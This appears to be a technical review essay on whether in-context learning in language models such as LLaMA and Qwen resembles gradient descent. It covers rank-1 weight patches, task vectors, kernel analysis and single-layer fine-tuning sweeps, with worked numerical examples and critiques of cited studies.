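| Model and training | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, ordinary gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, ordinary gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation pretrained, ordinary gradient descent | 0.12 | 0.10 |
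| Pretrained, layer-causal gradient descent | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the untrained models score at least as well as the pretrained one, which removes most of the support this measure gave to the theory. The pretrained model is ahead for attention scores, but most of its lead over the model with random weights comes from one dataset, SST-5, where it scored 0.31 against 0.05.

The layer-causal method has the highest averages, but they are still low, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. Its gradients are larger, so it changes the layers more, and Deutch and colleagues say they couldn't rule out side effects from this. They reused the settings for ordinary gradient descent without tuning them. They also report no layer-causal scores for untrained models. Those models did about as well as the pretrained one under ordinary training, so this control seems necessary before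 crediting the improvement to in-context learning.

The layer-causal method did worse than ordinary gradient descent in the results most relevant to the LLaMA experiment. On AG News, which isn't in the averages above, it scored 0.13 against 0.18 on one measure and 0.43 against 0.50 on the other. In layers 12 to 17, around the middle of the network, ordinary gradient descent was also clearly better at matching the changes in attention scores. Training and prompting do differ in layer causality, but enforcing it in training might not bring a middle-layer run much closer to the prompted model.

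An experimenter could easily test this by training W_V in layer 18 on the prediction that the readout gives at that layer, then comparing the result with the usual one-layer run. This would also save computation, because training wouldn't need layers 19 to 32.

### Layers that learn one after another

In the layer-causal method, all the layers compute their updates from the same pass. In the greedy account by Chen et al., lower layers change first and higher layers then respond to the lower layers' new outputs, which changes what the higher layers have left to learn.

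For example, suppose two layers each add a number to a running sum, u from the first and v from the second. Both start at zero, the target is 4, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. One step gives:

| Method | u | v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training both layers together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Greedy, first layer and then second | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training only the second layer | 0 | 2 | 2 |

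In the greedy case, the first layer has already halved the error when the second one starts, so the second layer moves only half as far. If only the second layer is trained, it starts from the full error and moves too far, but the sum still ends up too low because the first layer never changed. If in-context learning works like this, training only layer 18 produces the wrong update even for layer 18, because in the prompted model the 17 layers below have already processed the demonstrations.

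The toy example gives both layers the same target, but the account by Chen et al. doesn't require this. To test that account by training only one layer, an experimenter would first need to know what that layer is supposed to learn.

### The loss inside the model

For softmax attention there is an exact answer to what a layer could be learning. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use the fact that some function φ satisfies φ(k) · φ(q) = exp(k · q) for all keys and queries. This lets them write a softmax layer as a linear model, W φ(q), after one gradient step on the loss

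L(W) = −(1/ηD) Σᵢ (W_V xᵢ) · W φ(W_K xᵢ)

where xᵢ are the vectors of the demonstration tokens and D is the sum that makes the attention weights add up to one. The step adds (1/D) Σᵢ (W_V xᵢ) φ(W_K xᵢ)ᵀ to W. Applying the new W to the query then gives what the layer outputs.

In this loss, each training example is a single token, not a headline with its topic, and the target is that token's own value vector, W_V xᵢ. The result doesn't require special weights, so it would also hold for an untrained model, as would the rewriting by Dai and colleagues. The learning rate cancels out. D depends on the new input, so each input has its own loss.

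W_V supplies the targets and stays fixed throughout. The matrix W changes, but it isn't one of LLaMA's weights. Training W_V would therefore change the targets of the hidden learning problem instead of simulating its solution.

In the linear-attention construction, the sub-model's weight w does sit inside W_V, so training W_V makes more sense. But the two losses can still move w in opposite directions. Suppose w is 1, and a demonstration has the input 3 and the label "Sports", which the sub-model represents as the number 1. The sub-model predicts 3, so its squared-error loss calls for a lower weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w to

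1 − 0.1 × (3 − 1) × 3 = 0.4

Now suppose that the frozen layers above turn the score s = wx into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for "Sports". For a score of 3 this is 0.953, which is still below 1, so the next-token loss calls for a higher weight, and one step takes w to

1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.953) × 3 = 1.014

Both steps use the same demonstration, starting weight and learning rate. In the sub-model, the label is a numerical target for the output, whereas any change in score that makes the correct word more likely lowers the next-token loss.

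This example assumes that the trained weight acts on the output directly, as wx. The construction uses w only to compute errors on demonstrations in the context, and a one-layer run has no demonstrations there.

The demonstrations are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), and w starts at 0. The output now uses squared error too, so the kind of loss is no longer an issue. Each training text is one token, (x, 0), with its label slot empty. If the token can't attend to itself, the layer adds nothing, the gradient is zero, and w stays at 0.

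LLaMA's tokens do attend to themselves. In that case the score is x², the value is wx, and P multiplies their product by 0.05. After the sign flip at the output, the prediction is

−0.05 w x³

To predict positive labels, w has to become negative. The one-layer run and the sub-model's own regression then give these results, where the predictions are for a new input of 3:

| | w after 1 step | Prediction | w after training to convergence | Prediction |
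|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-model's regression | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| One-layer run on W_V | −0.085 | 0.11 | −10.5 | 14.1 |

This layer is constructed to perform gradient descent when it reads the demonstrations, but the one-layer run doesn't match it. Searching more layers or trying more learning rates would not help, because the update has the wrong sign.

LLaMA might not behave like this example, because a real network has other layers that could make the trained weight's effect on the output more useful. Trying the one-layer run on small transformers trained for regression, where there is strong evidence of gradient descent in the forward pass, could show how much the mismatch matters. If the run fails there too, its failure in LLaMA is almost no evidence about whether LLaMA has a hidden sub-model.

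## Testing in-context learning without guessing the layer

Training one layer requires a guess about where the hidden sub-model is. Researchers can avoid this guess by starting with the prompted model. They measure what the demonstrations change inside it, then look for a change to the weights or activations that has the same effect without the demonstrations. The problem with this approach is that many different changes have the same effect.

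### A prompt as a rank-1 change of weights

Take the last token x of a prompt, in one layer. Let A(C, x) be the attention output when the token can see the context C, and A(x) the output without that context. The MLP multiplies this vector by its first matrix, W, and then does the rest of its work, f, so the result is f(W A(C, x)). Dherin and colleagues asked how W would have to change for the layer to give the same result without the context:

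(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

If ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x) is what the context adds to the attention output, then ΔW has to turn A(x) into W ΔA. This matrix does it, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖²:

ΔW = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

It is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest adapters in the work on emergent misalignment. The result is exact for any f and any kind of attention, including softmax.

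For example, let W = [2 0; 0 1], A(x) = (1, 1) and A(C, x) = (2, 1). Then ΔA is (1, 0), W ΔA is (2, 0) and ‖A(x)‖² is 2, so

ΔW = [1 1; 0 0],  W + ΔW = [3 1; 0 1]

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (4, 1), which is also what the old matrix makes of (2, 1).

In a real transformer, the attention output is also added directly to the residual stream, so ΔA has to reach the stream without passing through W. Dherin and colleagues add it to the bias at the end of the MLP. LLaMA has no such bias, but *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that another rank-1 change, to the MLP's output matrix, has the same effect. The paper also covers the MLPs of LLaMA and Gemma, which apply two matrices to the input instead of one. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025)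 extends the formula to later layers, other token positions and layer normalisation. All these versions compare the MLP's input with and without the context and change the weights to compensate for the difference.

Goldwaser and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They removed the prompt, patched the layers one after another, and recomputed the patches for every new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model always chose the same token as the prompted one. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two agreed only 87.5% of the time because the method divides by very small numbers. A more stable version of the patch raised agreement to 100%. The experiment confirms that the algebra works in a real network, but it could not show whether the network was learning.

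### One patch per question

The patch depends on the new input x. Suppose a second question has the attention output (1, −1), and the context again adds (1, 0). The right result is W(2, −1) = (4, −1), but the matrix patched for the first question gives (2, −1), the same as the unpatched matrix, because the two questions' attention outputs are perpendicular. Attention outputs in real models usually aren't perpendicular, so an old patch would have some effect, though rarely the right one.

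Claim A requires one trained matrix W_S that works for every new input. The claim would be nearly trivial if experimenters could use a new matrix for each question. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that changing only the last layer could in theory absorb the whole context, although this causes practical problems.

The same algebra even works for W_V. In the last layer, each head multiplies its slice of W_V by a weighted average of token vectors, and a rank-1 change to that slice can turn the result into any vector we choose. If the layer's output matrix is invertible, attention can then add whatever is missing from the residual stream. So for any single headline, some change to the last layer's W_V makes the model's prediction match the prompted LLaMA's exactly. It is harder to find a change that also works for other headlines.

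*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) looks for such a shared patch. Given the exact patches for a set of examples, it finds the single patch with the smallest squared error, which is a sum of rank-1 updates. In the example above, the patches for the two questions are [1 1; 0 0] and [1 −1; 0 0]. Their sum, [2 0; 0 0], is correct for both questions, while their average gives only half the context's effect.

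With more questions than dimensions, there is generally no exact shared patch, so experiments have to measure how well the best approximate one does on new questions. This is a much better test of claim A than the identity, which can't fail.

It must also hold in an untrained network, and for a context such as a shopping list. Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of each additional context token as a gradient step, on a loss that changes from token to token. But they define each loss using the weight change it is supposed to explain. Dai and colleagues' rewriting of attention has the same weakness. Goldwaser and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm, and that infinitely many other updates would give the same output.

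One experiment by Dherin and colleagues compares the formula with real training. They trained a single-block transformer on linear regression, then fine-tuned only its MLP matrix on the examples from a new prompt, one at a time. The test loss fell in a similar way to the loss computed from the formula. Because the model has only one block, they didn't have to guess which layer to train. However, many learning methods would lower the loss as examples come in, so similar loss curves don't show that the weights changed in the same way.

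### One vector in the middle of the network

If in-context learning produces something that works for every question, it might be easier to find among the activations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) looked for it with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the model should answer "Yellow".

They first ran the demonstrations with a dummy question, "Plum →", and saved the last arrow's vector after some layer L. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the arrow's vector at layer L with the saved one. The later layers could still get information about corn through attention, but information about the task could come only from the saved vector.

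Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, including LLaMA-7B, using the vector in place of demonstrations kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. With neither, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer, chosen on separate data, was an intermediate one in every model. Hendel and colleagues also put the vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a task of converting letters to upper case, the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time.

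The vector came from a different question, so it carries over from one input to another, unlike the patch in the identity. However, all the tasks had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the model builds the vector.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on correctly labeled prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the labels, which made the task hard to infer, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J they took the top ten, which were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the labels of the demonstrations. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs.

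Adding this vector to the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the prompt's effect the vector reproduces. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector's effect drops sharply when it is added at a late layer.

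The search that selects the heads uses the correct answers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead picks heads by how far their outputs deviate from an average prediction. Between 7 and 10 of its ten heads stayed the same across different sets of prompts, so the selection doesn't seem to depend on a few particular examples.

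### From a middle-layer vector to a middle-layer matrix

These results are a good reason to look at the middle of the network, but they give less support to the exact layers in the LLaMA-7B study. Todd and colleagues added their vectors about a third of the way up, which is around layer 11 in a 32-layer model, while the study's middle range began at layer 16. The sharp drop in late layers also makes layers 29 to 32 an unpromising place to install a task.

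They give even less reason to train W_V there, because the layer where a vector works best may not be the layer that produces it. Hendel and colleagues' vector is the sum of everything the first L layers added. Todd and colleagues combined heads from several layers before adding the result at one point, so changing one value matrix can't change all of those heads.

A prompted model also doesn't need new weights to make the task vector, because its heads read the demonstrations' labels with their ordinary value matrices. In a one-layer run there are no demonstrations at test time, so the trained W_V would have to create the task vector from the question alone.

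A value matrix could do that job if the questions have something in common. Suppose every question ends in an arrow, and the token vectors there have the form h = c + e, where c is always the same and e varies. The change

ΔW_V = u cᵀ / ‖c‖²

adds u (1 + c · e / ‖c‖²) to the arrow's value vector, which is close to the constant u if e is small or nearly perpendicular to c. With a suitable u, the layer can write approximately the same task vector every time (as long as the last token attends to the arrow). But the matrix now responds to the arrow, so the method may stop working if the next question ends in a colon. Gradient descent might find this solution or a different one, and in neither case would it show that the prompted model updates W_V.

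Task vectors don't settle whether in-context learning is gradient descent either, because finding one shows where the model keeps the result but not how the model computed it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that task vectors are linear combinations of the demonstrations. A gradient step on a linear model, starting from zero, and a plain average of the demonstrations are both weighted sums of this kind.

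### Training on the prompted activations

*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025), which shares its first two authors with the LLaMA-7B study, compared prompted and fine-tuned models layer by layer. It used Qwen3 with 4 billion weights and Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, fine-tuned on the same examples used in the prompts. It trained small adapters on the query, key and output matrices of attention in every layer, so this was neither full fine-tuning nor one-layer training.

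For 100 test inputs per dataset, they recorded the attention output of every layer at the answer tokens and computed the cosine similarity between the two models. The similarity was low, especially in the middle layers, and higher near the first and last layers. Comparing the activations themselves, rather than their changes from the original model, should make the two models look more alike, so the low similarity is more striking.

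Mishra and colleagues then trained models to imitate the prompted activations. For each training example, they used the remaining examples as demonstrations and recorded the attention outputs in all the layers. They trained the adapters to reproduce these outputs without demonstrations, and afterwards fine-tuned the model on the labels as usual. With four examples, Qwen3-4B reached these accuracies:

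| Task | Prompted | Ordinary fine-tuning | Activations only | Activations, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 82.7 | 90.4 |
| StrategyQA | 66.0 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| AG News | 30.0 | 27.9 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 70.9 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

(StrategyQA consists of true-or-false questions. The labels for AG News were the digits 0 to 3, and no method got far above the 25% expected from guessing.)

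Ordinary fine-tuning and the two-stage method use the same examples and can change the same weights. On SST-2, the adapters could therefore reach 90%, but ordinary training on the labels alone got them to only 65%. The one-layer run on LLaMA-7B also trained only on labels, so it may also have missed a better solution. To test this, an experimenter could train W_V in layer 18 to reproduce the prompted model's attention output in that layer. If W_V can't do this even for the training inputs, the matrix is the limitation. If it can, and the predictions on new headlines also move towards the prompted model's, the label loss was at least part of the problem.

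Training on a prompted model's full output probabilities can improve accuracy almost as much as training on its answers and activations together. In a test on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, ordinary fine-tuning on the prompted model's answers scored 28.2%. Training on its output probabilities raised this to 36.1%, because probabilities contain more information than the chosen tokens. Training on its answers and activations gave 37.0%. On SST-2, output probabilities helped much less.

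Mishra and colleagues also compared the directions in which the adapters changed the weights. Models trained in two stages shared about 39% of these directions with models trained only on activations, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning shared almost none with either. I would not read much into this. The two-stage models start from the activation-trained ones, so some overlap is unavoidable, and two unrelated small adapters in a space of thousands of dimensions will have almost no overlap. The overlap between two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random starts would be a useful baseline.

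In a smaller test on SST-2 with the 1-billion-weight Llama, the two-stage method scored 90.4% when it trained the query, key and output matrices, 88.7% when it trained the value matrix instead of the output matrix, and 65.7% when it trained only the query and key matrices. Letting training change the content that attention passes on seems to matter, but whether it does so through the value matrix or the output matrix seems to make little difference. All the layers had adapters, so this doesn't show that training one layer would be enough.

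### Sixteen examples in a small Qwen model

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares several of these methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million weights and 24 layers. It uses six tasks: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, English to French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. Each method had the same 16 examples, with three different splits of the data.

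For the trained rank-1 update, they added the product of a column vector and a row vector to the output matrix of one MLP, training about 5,800 parameters. They chose among five layers using 30 more labelled examples, which the prompted model didn't have. They also applied the formula from Dherin and colleagues without training, and used a script to write a task vector into an MLP.

Large language models such as Claude Fable 5.1 also edited the small model's weights directly. They could run the small model at most 50 times and couldn't compute gradients. Nobody told them about task vectors, but in 89 of 138 runs their main strategy was to measure the task vector and write it into the weights.

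| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as prompted model | Similarity of residual shift | Accuracy with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 16 examples | 89.3 | 100 | – | 89.1 |
| Training all weights | 86.5 | 80.8 | 0.41 | 56.0 |
| Trained rank-1 update | 88.2 | 82.7 | 0.54 | 48.1 |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 0.70 | 13.4 |
| Constant task vector, by script | 56.2 | 55.7 | 0.87 | 42.2 |
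| Fixed rank-1 formula | 12.8 | 12.4 | 0.39 | 13.5 |

The residual shift is the average change in the last prompt token's vector, relative to the original model without examples. The similarity is the cosine between the shift caused by an update and the shift caused by the prompt, averaged over the layers from the first one with changed weights upwards. The Fable figures cover only completed runs.

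The trained rank-1 update beat full fine-tuning on average, so its recovered share is about 102%. That lead comes entirely from the adding-seven task, where full fine-tuning was erratic and averaged 67.4%, while the rank-1 update averaged 86.3%. Full fine-tuning did better over the other five tasks, averaging 90.3% compared with 88.6% for the rank-1 update.

The formula's 12.8% doesn't refute the identity. Skianis and Likas averaged the patches for 16 questions, which weakens them, as in the example with two perpendicular questions, and their script could scale the result up by at most 1.3. They also applied the averaged patch only to the matrices that read the MLP's input. By their description, this omits the matching change at the output, which must supply the part of the prompt's effect that passes directly through the residual stream. They acknowledge that the method may be stronger than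 their implementation shows.

Skianis and Likas also varied the number of examples:

| Examples | Prompt | Training all weights | Trained rank-1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 88.4 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 88.6 |

With four or eight examples, training a change to a single matrix was as accurate as in-context learning, whereas in LLaMA-7B both one-layer and full fine-tuning were much less accurate. The single-matrix experiment trained a different matrix on easier tasks, and its 30 extra examples are a big advantage when there are only four to train on. Still, the result weakens the case that poor few-shot accuracy is a general property of gradient descent.

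### What similar outputs can't show

Fine-tuning and the Fable edits don't do what the prompt does, though accuracy and agreement alone might suggest that they do. When the question had the form "Q: … A:" instead of "Input: … Output:", the prompted model stayed at 89%, while the trained rank-1 update fell to 48% and the Fable edits fell to 13%.

The reason is visible in many of the edits. An editor typically chose an MLP unit that did almost nothing and gave it two new vectors. One made the unit respond to the end of an "Input: … Output:" prompt, and the other was the task vector, which the unit added to the residual stream. In 23 such working updates, the main unit's median activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. The unit detects the prompt format without using any examples, yet the edited model's answers match the prompted model's about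 as often as a fine-tuned model's do.

When GPT-6 Astra was told that its edits would be scored on four wordings, their average score over those wordings rose from 32% to 78%. On five further wordings, however, the edits scored only 20.9%, about the same as the fine-tuned models, while prompting reached 79.9%. The prompt had an advantage in that test because Skianis and Likas rewrote its examples in each new wording. A fairer comparison of what the models have learned would keep the old wording in the examples and change only the question.

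The similarity of the residual shifts is no better at identifying a mechanism. Full fine-tuning and the fixed formula have nearly the same average similarity to the prompt (0.41 and 0.39), but full fine-tuning gets 86.5% of the answers right and the formula gets 12.8%. The scripted task vector has the highest similarity in the table but gets only 56.2% right. On Llama-3.2-1B, edits for the two arithmetic tasks got every answer right with a similarity of about zero. These averages don't all cover the same layers, so small differences mean little, but the mismatch with accuracy is too large for that to explain.

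After the last layer, the shifts from fine-tuning had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.82 with those from prompting. This does not necessarily contradict the low similarity that Mishra and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The last layer's vector determines the next token, so models that give the same answers are bound to be fairly similar there. Mishra and colleagues found the biggest differences in the middle layers, where models can compute the same answer in different ways.

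Skianis and Likas also averaged the shifts over all the test questions before comparing them, which can hide differences. Suppose prompting shifts the vectors for two questions by (1, 2) and (1, −2), and fine-tuning shifts them by (1, −2) and (1, 2). For each question the similarity is −0.6, but both averages are (1, 0), so the similarity of the averages is 1.

Different activations don't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. In the identity, the attention output is A(x) in the patched layer and A(C, x) in the prompted layer, but the two layers' final outputs are exactly the same. Mishra and colleagues kept the MLPs frozen, so changes to an MLP couldn't compensate for a difference in attention output within a layer, though later layers could still compensate for earlier ones. In full fine-tuning, compensation could happen anywhere.

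Swapping activations between the models would be more informative than comparing the activations. An experimenter could take the last token's middle-layer vector from the fine-tuned model, insert it into the original model with a new question, and see whether the original model performs the task, as it does with a vector from a prompt. If it does, both kinds of learning produce a task representation that the same later layers can use. If it doesn't, the fine-tuned model probably relies on changes elsewhere, even if it gives the same answers.

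## How much of full fine-tuning one layer reproduces

Claim B is that training one layer imitates full fine-tuning. For a small training step, a simple formula relates the two.

### One term of a sum

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, X the training inputs, and g the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs on X. For each layer l, J_l(x) contains the derivatives of f(x) with respect to that layer's weights. One step of gradient descent changes the layer's weights by −η J_l(X)ᵀ g. Together, the changes in all the layers move the output by

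Δf(x) ≈ −η Σ_l K_l(x, X) g,  where K_l(x, X) = J_l(x) J_l(X)ᵀ

The matrix K_l, called a kernel, measures how far training on X moves the output for x by changing layer l. Full fine-tuning sums the kernels of all layers, while training only layer l uses K_l alone. Changing the learning rate only rescales K_l, so the two runs agree for all inputs and labels only if K_l is proportional to the sum of all the kernels.

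Take f(x) = w₁x + w₂x², where the two weights play the part of two layers and both start at zero. The only training example is x = 1 with the target 1, and the test input is x = 2. The derivatives are x and x², which gives these results:

| Trained weights | Kernel at the training input | Kernel between test and training input | Ratio | Prediction for x = 2 after fitting x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
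| w₁ only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₂ only | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All three runs fit the training example perfectly. The full update moves the test output three times as far as the training output, while the w₁-only update moves it twice as far. Changing the learning rate doesn't remove this difference, and it can't be seen in the training loss.

The recovered share can exceed 100% even when the full run has converged, because freezing a layer prevents updates to it that would have generalised badly. For example, if the true rule is x², the right answer at x = 2 is 4, which the w₂-only run gets and the full run misses.

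With one training example, the prediction from full fine-tuning is an average of the predictions from training each layer alone, weighted by each layer's kernel at the training input. A layer with most of the total weight is therefore a good stand-in for full fine-tuning. If all 32 layers of a model contributed equally, each would have about 3% of the weight, and a single layer could match full fine-tuning only if its kernel happened to be proportional to the sum of all the layers' kernels.

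The calculation assumes that the derivatives stay the same during training. They do in the example, which is linear in its weights, but the layers of a transformer feed into each other, so the derivatives for one layer depend on the weights of the others. Suppose the output is u · v, and both weights start at 1. Raising either one to 2 adds 1 to the output, but raising both adds 3, which is 1 more than the sum of the separate changes. The small-step approximation fails when training moves the weights far enough for these joint effects to matter, as it may with high learning rates, long runs or a pretrained model whose first answers are far from the labels.

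*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the kernel picture on 14 language tasks and found that it often describes real fine-tuning when a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word. A likely reason is that the pretrained model already gives sensible answers to such a prompt, so the weights don't have to move far. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also describes kernel behaviour as conditional on the prompt and the scale of training. The LLaMA-7B runs used 200 passes over at most eight examples, so they may not have met these conditions.

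Most full fine-tuning uses Adam, which changes how much each layer contributes to the sum. Adam's first step moves every weight by about η, however small its gradient, so a layer with small gradients contributes more than it would under plain gradient descent. Suppose the training example is x = 2 with target 1. Training both weights to fit it with plain gradient descent gives a prediction of 0.30 for x = 1, while scaling Adam's first step to fit it gives 0.33. Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to Adam.

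The same algebra shows why the success of ordinary LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, is not evidence that training one layer would be enough. LoRA adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix, with A random and B zero at the start. For two tokens with inputs h and h′ and error signals δ and δ′, training the full matrix contributes (δ · δ′)(h · h′) to the kernel, while training B contributes (δ · δ′)(Ah · Ah′). With suitable scaling and enough rows, a random A roughly preserves the dot products, so adapters in every layer approximate every term in the kernel. Training one layer keeps one term exactly and drops the others.

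### Thirty-two layers, one at a time

The most direct evidence for supervised training comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers separately with ordinary gradients, on up to 1,000 examples per task, and compared the results with full fine-tuning.

One of the tasks was DROP, a reading test whose questions require steps such as counting or arithmetic. It uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit for the words that an answer shares with the correct one. The untrained model scored 19.73 and the fully fine-tuned one 48.74, so the gain to recover is 29.01 points. Training only layer 6 gave 47.48, which is a recovered share of

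(47.48 − 19.73) / 29.01 = 95.7%

On WSC, the test of what pronouns refer to, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.54 to 71.15, and layer 8 alone reached exactly the same score. The shares for all the layers, numbered from 0, are:

| Layers | Recovered share on DROP | Recovered share on WSC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 83–92% | 69–92% |
| 5–9 | 87–96% | 89–100% |
| 10–14 | 78–90% | 61–86% |
| 15–19 | 61–71% | 58–81% |
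| 20–24 | 53–56% | 56–69% |
| 25–31 | 49–57% | 50–72% |

Shen and colleagues numbered LLaMA-7B's layers from 1, so their middle range, 16 to 20, is layers 15 to 19 here. On both tasks, those layers recovered about two thirds of the gain on average. The deep range, 28 to 31, recovered 49–56% on DROP and 67–72% on WSC. Training a layer near the middle would work noticeably worse than training almost any layer in the bottom third.

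These shares come from training a whole layer on up to 1,000 examples, while the LLaMA-7B study trained only a value matrix, W_V, on at most eight. The sweep therefore doesn't include a recovered share for W_V, and its results can't safely be used to derive one.

The differences between neighbouring layers mean little. WSC has 104 test questions, and full fine-tuning got 36 more of them right than the untrained model, so each question accounts for almost 3 percentage points of recovered share. Layer 8 beat layer 5 by only three questions, and its perfect score is the best of 32 attempts, so part of it is probably luck. On DROP, with up to 1,000 test examples, the sampling error is roughly 5 percentage points of share, which is too large to tell layer 6 from layer 3 but small enough to show that both are better than layer 18.

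COPA, the multiple-choice test, is not useful for measuring how much of full fine-tuning one layer reproduces, because full fine-tuning gained only 5 points there, from 81 to 86. Training single layers gave scores between 80 and 90, so the recovered shares run from −20% (layer 27) to 180% (layer 20). When a study reports such percentages without the underlying gain, readers can mistake noise for a real effect.

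On DROP, the share falls as the trained layer moves up the network. A plausible reason is that fewer layers remain to use the change. A change in layer 6 can alter how the model represents the numbers in the passage, and 25 later layers can then move and combine that information. A change in the last layer can affect the next answer token only through the vector at the position that predicts it, because no later layer reads the vectors at the passage tokens.

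Half of the gain still seems a lot for such a restricted change, but part of it may come from learning to answer briefly. Before fine-tuning, a model that adds an explanation loses F1 points even when it has found the right number. Training a late layer could shorten its answers without making it better at reading.

### Without gradients, the ranking changes

Forward-only training produces a different pattern in the same model. On DROP, Yu and colleagues raised the whole model's score to 39.85 this way, a gain of 20.12 points. The next table gives recovered shares on DROP for a few layers, each measured against the full run with the same kind of training:

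| Trained layer | With gradients | Forward-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 106% |
| 6 | 96% | 69% |
| 15 | 71% | 36% |
| 16 | 71% | 8% |
| 18 | 61% | 3% |
| 31 | 49% | 31% |

Layer 16 goes from a fair substitute to a nearly useless one, though the model, task and data are the same. The contrast is less extreme on WSC, where layers 15 to 19 recovered between 11% and 43% of the forward-only gain, and on DROP, where layers 2 to 14 recovered between 38% and 72%. Layer 1 is the best layer on all three tasks, but "dominant" describes it better on COPA than on DROP. On COPA, only four layers improved on the untrained score, and three of those did so by one question.

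The kernel sum doesn't predict this difference, because forward-only training follows the gradient on average. The difference comes from noise, which matters less in an early layer with very large activations because random changes there produce a stronger signal. Yu and colleagues found that a large effect on the loss isn't enough for a layer to train well. Random changes to layer 30, near the top, moved the loss noticeably, but training it recovered just 9% of the forward-only gain on DROP.

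On WSC, much of layer 1's advantage comes from a few MLP channels with extremely large activations. Training only the top 1% of these outlier channels raised accuracy to 62.5, nearly the 63.5 of the full forward-only run, while training the MLP without them left accuracy at 37.5. On COPA, training the same 1% gave only 2 of the 6 points gained from training layer 1.

The sweep over all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which used only forward-only training, gives weaker evidence. Whole-model training left WSC accuracy unchanged at 70.19, so the share recovered by a single layer is undefined. On DROP, whole-model training gained 0.57 points and layer 6 alone gained 2.39, a share of over 400%, but 31 of the 36 layers ended below the untrained model. COPA is a little more informative. Whole-model training gained 7 points, layer 6 gained 8, and the next best layer, 17, gained 5.

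The average over nine tasks is stronger evidence for layer 6 than the sweep is. Training that layer alone raised Qwen3-8B's average from 75.62 to 85.67. This is 113% of the gain from training the whole model without gradients (84.52) and 79% of the gain from training it with gradients (88.36). There is no matching sweep with gradients for Qwen3-8B, so the evidence for a smooth decline with depth in supervised training comes from one model and mainly from one task.

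Yu and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, another method that needs no gradients, on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training all of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy substantially, from 29.15% to 58.70%. Layer 6, which was chosen beforehand from its activations, recovered 79% of this gain when trained alone, clearly less than full training. Layer 0 recovered 21% and layer 34 recovered 10%.

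### What one layer did in the full run

A layer that can learn a task alone need not be the layer that does the work when everything trains together. To compare the two, Yu and colleagues took the models after whole-model forward-only training, kept the changes in one layer, and reset all the other layers to their pretrained weights. For layer 1 of LLaMA2-7B, the recovered shares are:

| Task | Layer 1 trained alone | Layer 1's changes kept from the full run |
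|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96% | 91% |
| DROP | 106% | 57% |
| WSC | 104% | 7% |
| COPA | 120% | 100% |

On SST-2, layer 1 holds most of what the full run learned. On WSC, layer 1 can learn the whole task but holds almost none of what the full run learned. The other layers hold little of it too, with layer 7 recovering the most at 11%.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the layers' changes may depend on each other, as in the u · v case, so that one layer's change stops working without the others. But the WSC result could also arise without any interaction. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model prefers a wrong answer by 1.6 in log-odds, and each of the 32 layers shifts the preference by 0.1 towards the right one. Together they shift it by 3.2 and correct the answer, while any single layer leaves it wrong. Measuring accuracy would then miss the 32 equal contributions, even though they add up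 exactly as the small-step formula predicts.

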